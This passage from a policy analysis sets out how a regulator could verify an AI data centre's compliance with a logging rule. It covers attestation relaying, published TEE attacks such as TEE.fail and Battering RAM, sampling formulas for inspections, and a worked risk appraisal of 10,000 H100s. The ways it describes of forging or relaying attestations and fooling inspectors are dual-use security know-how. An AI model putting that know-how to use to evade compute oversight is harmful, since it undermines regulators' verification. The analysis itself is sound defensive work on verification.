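An operator can also falsify the logs without a stolen key by relaying a genuine machine's attestation. If the regulator collects the logs over an encrypted connection to a server in the data centre, the operator can connect the regulator to a different, unattested machine that sends false logs, and pass on the genuine server's attestation.

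The usual defence against relaying is to tie the attestation to the connection, which normally uses TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of doing this and found that none prevented relaying. The flaw affects products including the system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. Sardar (2026) attributes it to tying the evidence to a server whose identity the client hasn't yet confirmed.

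Sardar, in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, doubts that attestation during the opening exchange of a connection can ever protect the data that follows. He proposes attesting afterwards, an approach still under formal analysis. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which ties the attestation to the receiving end of the current connection without changing existing applications.

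In *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), the organisation that manages a server signs a certificate for the processor's unique identifier, and the appraiser checks that the identifier in the attestation matches. The check adds about five milliseconds. An attestation relayed from a machine outside the organisation would fail the check, and the organisation can withdraw a certificate without waiting for the chipmaker. Sakurai assumes that the organisation is trustworthy and that attackers can't touch its machines, so for a regulator the certificate has the same weakness as Intel's proposed endorsement by the operator.

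The Proof of Cloud Alliance, as Sakurai describes it, comes closer to what a regulator needs. Several organisations jointly keep a registry of processors and their locations, and a new entry needs a majority vote and evidence, such as from a visit by members. Sakurai considers this too costly for ordinary users. A regulator might accept the cost because the evidence would come from people other than the operator.

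Relaying also limits which second sources are useful. If power readings or chip counts reach the regulator through the same connection as the logs, someone who diverts that connection can falsify all of them. The regulator should collect corroborating data through its own devices and network link.

### How many chips to inspect

Physical inspection uses neither the chip's key nor the operator's network. The IAEA has a standard formula for how many items to examine. If a site has *N* items, the violator must have altered at least *D* of them, and the inspector accepts a probability β of missing them all, the sample size is

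*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*D*))

rounded up. The table applies it to 10,000 accelerators.

| Accelerators altered | Sample for a 50% chance of including one | Sample for a 90% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4 | 12 |
| 100 | 70 | 228 |
| 10 | 670 | 2,057 |

The IAEA uses detection levels of 20%, 50% and 90%. It treats the chance of selecting an altered item separately from the chance of recognising it, so an inspector who sometimes misses tampering needs a larger sample to reach the same level, as in the earlier example.

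Modified firmware is easier to hide than nuclear material because an operator can reinstall the approved version before the inspectors arrive. A scheduled visit might therefore have a *q* near 1 for the logging rule. The IAEA conducts some inspections without notice and uses seals and cameras to track what happens between visits. Tamper-evident seals on the server cases would stop an operator from secretly adding an interposer, but not from changing firmware remotely, so the regulator would still need surprise visits.

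### When to require corroboration, and from which source

To find how much corroboration it needs, the regulator divides the highest odds of a violation it will accept by the odds that remain after the attestation. In the example, the attestation alone leaves a 3.3% chance of a violation, which already meets a 5% limit. A 1% limit requires a second source that multiplies the odds by 0.29 or less. With a 5% false-alarm rate, no source with *c* above 0.28 can do that, however precise it is. If the source would otherwise miss 20% of violators, *c* has to be about 0.1 or lower.

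Corroboration should therefore become compulsory when a chip reaches its expiry date under the regulator's limit, or when somebody publishes a break that the operator could use. In the second case, *f* is close to 100% and the chance of a violation is back to 10%. One independent source with a *q* of 0.2 and a 5% false-alarm rate would reduce it to 2.3%, and two such sources that were also independent of each other would reduce it to 0.5%. Similarly, the IAEA normally applies two containment or surveillance measures where nuclear material is difficult to verify.

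To keep *c* low, the regulator should reject sources that use the chip's key, send their data through the operator's machines, or rely on the operator's word. The IAEA is just as strict about its own equipment, and its inspectors can't draw independent conclusions from a device's data if someone has compromised a component critical to the device's security.

| Claim | Sources available now | Sources that add little |
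|---|---|---|
| The chips run approved firmware and log their work | Surprise inspections of a random sample; protected staff reports | Location checks; monitoring software that the operator installs |
| The chips are where the operator says | Physical inspection | Pings signed with the chip's key |
| The logs name the right model | Re-running parts of the declared training; staff interviews | CPU attestations from servers with a published break |
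| The operator has no undeclared chips | Sales and custody records; intelligence | Attestations from declared chips |

For the logging rule, surprise inspections should come first, because they can also serve as a renewal check if the inspectors open the servers. Staff reports are the best addition, since employees can still talk even if someone finds a way to fool the inspectors. Power meters owned by the regulator could replace some visits once independent teams have tried to defeat the meters.

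## A worked appraisal of one fleet of chips

In October 2027, the H100 will have been on sale for five years. Suppose that by then nobody has published a way to extract its key, and the regulator appraises the data centre's 10,000 accelerators. The regulator starts from a 10% chance that the operator is breaking the logging rule and will accept at most 1%. Every rate below is an assumption.

### Three kinds of operator

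The break rate, λ, depends on who holds the chips. The appraisal uses 0.02 a year for a smuggler, 0.10 for a well-funded firm and 0.30 for a state. Ansari sorts adversaries into similar tiers. RAND's scores are consistent with all three values, although the value for a state falls between the two ways of reading those scores. The disclosure rate, δ, is 0.145 a year, based on the average life of the secret exploits RAND studied. The silence formula then gives the forgery probability, *f*.

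| Operator | Assumed λ | *f* after 1 silent year | *f* after 3 | *f* after 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggler | 0.02 | 2% | 5% | 7% |
| Well-funded firm | 0.10 | 9% | 22% | 31% |
| State | 0.30 | 24% | 53% | 69% |

The firm's row fits the example best, because a company with $300 million of chips can pay for a laboratory. The smuggler's row applies to much smaller sites.

The state's row assumes that the state has to find a break itself. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* suggests that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys of the processors they ship, and that a government could secretly order them to hand over the keys for particular machines. The essay calls this speculative. If it is right, and if the same applies to NVIDIA, a state with legal power over the manufacturer could forge attestations from the first day, and *f* would be close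 to 100% at every age.

### Which assumptions matter

The next table shows how the firm's result at year five changes if the regulator halves or doubles one assumption and keeps the others the same.

| Assumption | *f* if halved | *f* if doubled | Chance of a violation if halved | Chance of a violation if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rate, 0.145 | 35% | 24% | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| Break rate, 0.10 | 17% | 54% | 1.8% | 5.6% |
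| Starting chance of a violation, 10% | 31% | 31% | 1.6% | 7.2% |

The break rate matters much more than the disclosure rate. The starting chance of a violation doesn't affect *f*, but it changes the final answer even more than the break rate does.

Evidence about δ could decide the firm's case under a 5% limit, but not under a 1% limit. To meet the 1% limit, the firm's *f* would have to fall from 31% to 9.1%. That would require a δ of about 1.1, meaning that secret breaks became public after 11 months on average instead of RAND's 6.9 years.

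### When confidence lapses

With a 10% starting chance and a 1% limit, the regulator can tolerate an *f* of at most 9.1%. The table shows how long after the chip goes on sale each operator's *f* reaches that value.

| Operator | 1% limit, no credit for silence | 1% limit, with credit for silence | 5% limit, no credit for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggler | 4.8 years | 7.8 years | 32 years |
| Well-funded firm | 11 months | 12 months | 6.4 years |
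| State | 4 months | 4 months | 2.1 years |

For the firm, confidence in the H100's attestations ended in September 2023. The period of confidence starts when the chip type goes on sale, so it was already over for an operator that bought its chips in 2024. A regulator with a strict limit therefore needs other evidence about a firm or a state from the start, not only once the chips get old.

The regulator shouldn't take the 32 years in the last column literally, because the figure assumes that a smuggler's abilities never improve.

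### What each remedy achieves

At year five the regulator has two remedies, a renewal check and a second source of evidence. Assume the renewal check catches 80% of breaks (*d* = 0.8). The second source misses 20% of violators (*q* = 0.2), wrongly fails 5% of honest operators (*a* = 0.05) and shares no cause of failure with the attestation. The table gives the chance of a violation if the operator passes every check, with credit for five silent years.

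| Evidence | Smuggler | Well-funded firm | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation alone | 0.8% | 3.3% | 7.2% |
| Attestation and renewal check | 0.2% | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| Attestation and second source | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| All three | 0.03% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

For the firm, either remedy alone meets the 1% limit, but the renewal check barely does. A clean inspection lowers *f* to 8.2%, and without further credit for silence, *f* climbs back to 9.1% in about five weeks. If the second source stays in place and the operator keeps passing, *f* can rise to 43% before the chance of a violation exceeds 1%, which takes 4.8 years.

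The regulator shouldn't wait that long, because the second source may share a weakness with the attestation. With yearly inspections, *f* would be 17% just before each inspection, and a pass from the second source would then leave a 0.4% chance of a violation. The plan would still meet the limit if the chance of a common cause were as high as 38%.

For a state, the regulator needs both remedies, and even then the result holds for only about eight months.

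**Is an 80% detection rate realistic?** According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, checking chips for tampering should be easy if they were tamper-evident to begin with, so the regulator would first have to find out whether H100s are tamper-evident. The paper also proposes counting chips by their unique identifiers, which could help because an operator that ruined some H100s while learning to extract keys would have to account for them.

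A check of the servers' memory slots is less reliable. KU Leuven warned that someone with access to a motherboard could carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace. An operator that used TEE.fail to steal a CPU's key could remove the equipment the same afternoon and keep signing attestations with the key. For attacks like these, *d* may be close to zero unless the inspectors arrive while one is under way.

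If the same inspectors carry out both the surprise firmware inspections and the renewal check, one well-prepared operator can defeat both, which is a common-cause failure. It would be better to also have a source of evidence that doesn't depend on those inspectors.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't depend on the chips. The regulator records a hash and a timestamp for all traffic entering or leaving the data centre, and can later require the operator to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. An extracted GPU key wouldn't help the operator do this. The method yields only raw evidence, though, so somebody still has to check that the declared work was correct and allowed.

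Software that recognises AI training from power and network use is closer to being ready. Ansari reports classifiers that were 95% accurate across ten model designs, but only with cooperative cloud providers. Nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work, so the 95% figure is of little use for estimating *q*. *a* is also unknown, because nobody has published how often power monitoring mistakes other computing for AI training.

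*Proof of Cloud* (2025), which is separate from the alliance of the same name, ties a CPU's attestation to a second security chip in the server to show that the machine is in a particular provider's data centre. Like Intel's proposed endorsement, this gives almost no extra assurance when the provider is the suspect.

### The part of the risk that no chip can address

These results assume that any violation takes place on the declared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that hidden facilities are the hardest part of an AI agreement to police. Satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, roughly the size of this data centre, but may miss smaller ones, such as a separate building with 2,000 undeclared H100s, which would use about 2 megawatts. Sales records help, but hundreds of thousands to millions of the world's AI chips have no known owner.

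Suppose two of the regulator's ten percentage points of doubt concern undeclared chips and the other eight forgery. For the firm at year five, the chance of a violation after the attestation is then 4.7% instead of 3.3%. Adding both remedies lowers it only to 2.3%, because an operator that cheats with undeclared chips still passes every check on its declared ones. Even perfect evidence about the declared chips would leave a 2.2% chance.

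To meet the 1% limit, the regulator must use sales records, intelligence and staff reports to reduce its doubt about undeclared chips to less than one percentage point. If it can't, it should apply the limit only to the declared fleet and report the risk from undeclared chips separately.

### Revising the appraisal after news

The silence formula stops applying to a route once somebody publishes an attack on it. On 27 October 2025, Intel's TDX had been on sale for 2.8 years, and the formula would have given the firm an *f* of about 21%. The next day, researchers published the TEE.fail attack. For an operator that held the server, *f* rose to nearly 100%, and the chance of a violation behind a valid TDX attestation went from 2.3% back to the original 10%. The key's age made no difference, because the attack works equally well on a new processor.

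The change applies only to claims that depend on the broken route. The regulator can keep its 31% estimate for the GPU's own key, but it should stop relying on the CPU's attestation as evidence of which model the chips trained.

DDRop also makes inspections less useful. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that earlier attacks on current memory had to slow it down, which made them easier to notice. Their circuit board runs at full speed. It also doesn't extract the signing key, so Intel has no stolen key to revoke. A regulator that counted on slow memory as a warning sign should lower *d*.

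Buying newer chips wouldn't remove the problem. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the same pairing of TDX and GPU attestations on the generation after the H100.

Firmware updates can fix some flaws. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes a missing firmware check in some server processors that let an administrator redirect certain traffic inside the chip and possibly undermine SEV-SNP. AMD released the main updates in November and December 2025 and published the flaw in April 2026. Its bulletin lists the minimum firmware version that an attestation should report for each processor family, so a regulator can reject any server that reports a lower one.

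That repair restores confidence only about this one flaw. In September, XCA published Mior, which also corrupts the routing inside AMD processors. It sends the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls instead of memory. The startup checks pass, but important memory protections never start.

A minimum version requirement can also fail to exclude older versions, because an operator that used Shen and Qin's attack can sign as whichever version the regulator demands.

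So after a fix, the regulator should lower *f* no further than its value before the news, and should raise λ if the same component keeps failing. If the firm found secret breaks as often as researchers have defeated AMD's SEV family, about 0.6 times a year, *f* would pass 9.1% about two months after a patch that fixed every earlier vulnerability.

**Slow defaults.** The regulator also has to make sure its own software gets updated reference data. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, an appraiser that doesn't ask for "early" reference data now gets updates 12 months after disclosure, about twice the delay that used to be common. Intel disclosed a set of TDX flaws on 10 February 2026, so an appraiser using the default will keep rating servers without those fixes as up to date until 10 February 2027.

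**Recovering after a break with no fix.** Intel can't repair the memory encryption that TEE.fail exploits, but a factory reset can cancel a stolen identity. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that the reset gives an Intel processor a new platform identifier, which invalidates any endorsement of the old one. Inspectors could watch the operator reset each of the 1,250 servers, look for circuit boards in the memory slots, record the new identifiers and seal the cases. Without the seals, the operator could steal the new key in about 15 minutes once the inspectors had left.

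The regulator can also move some of the checking out of the operator's reach. *Attestable Audit* (2026), which proposes running audits of confidential software inside protected virtual machines, recommends that a neutral third party host those machines, because a party with a reason to cheat shouldn't have physical access. The operator's 10,000 accelerators have to stay where they are, but the computers that re-run samples of its declared training could sit in a data centre it doesn't control.

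### What the appraiser should record

A verdict of "trusted" is hard to revise when something changes, because nobody can tell which assumption it depended on. The record below is for the firm in October 2027, after a clean inspection and a pass from the second source.

| Item | Entry for this fleet |
|---|---|
| Claim | All 10,000 declared H100s run approved firmware and log their work |
| Not covered | Undeclared chips; which model the chips trained |
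| Assumptions | Well-funded firm; λ = 0.10; δ = 0.145; 10% starting chance of a violation; *d* = 0.8; *q* = 0.2; *a* = 0.05; no common cause |
| Result | *f* of 8.2%; 0.2% chance of a violation |
| Expiry date | October 2028, or mid-November 2027 if the second source stops |
| Early expiry | A published attack on the H100's key or on elliptic-curve signatures; a flaw in how the regulator's connection to the servers uses attestation; the end of the manufacturer's support; a refused inspection |
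| Corroboration required | Continuous evidence that doesn't use the chip's key or the operator's network, plus a surprise inspection by October 2028 |

Two of the triggers are easy to overlook. The connection flaw that SC Media reported in July 2026 let attackers relay attestations without breaking any chip or key. The end of support matters because Intel warns that it may not evaluate whether processors past their servicing date are protected against newly disclosed flaws. A lack of warnings about an old server may therefore only mean that nobody has checked.

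Writing down the rates also lets someone who disagrees with them redo the calculation. An appraiser who thinks the firm finds breaks as often as public researchers do, at 0.20 a year, would calculate a 2.0% chance of a violation after the inspection alone, which exceeds the limit, and a 0.4% chance with the second source.
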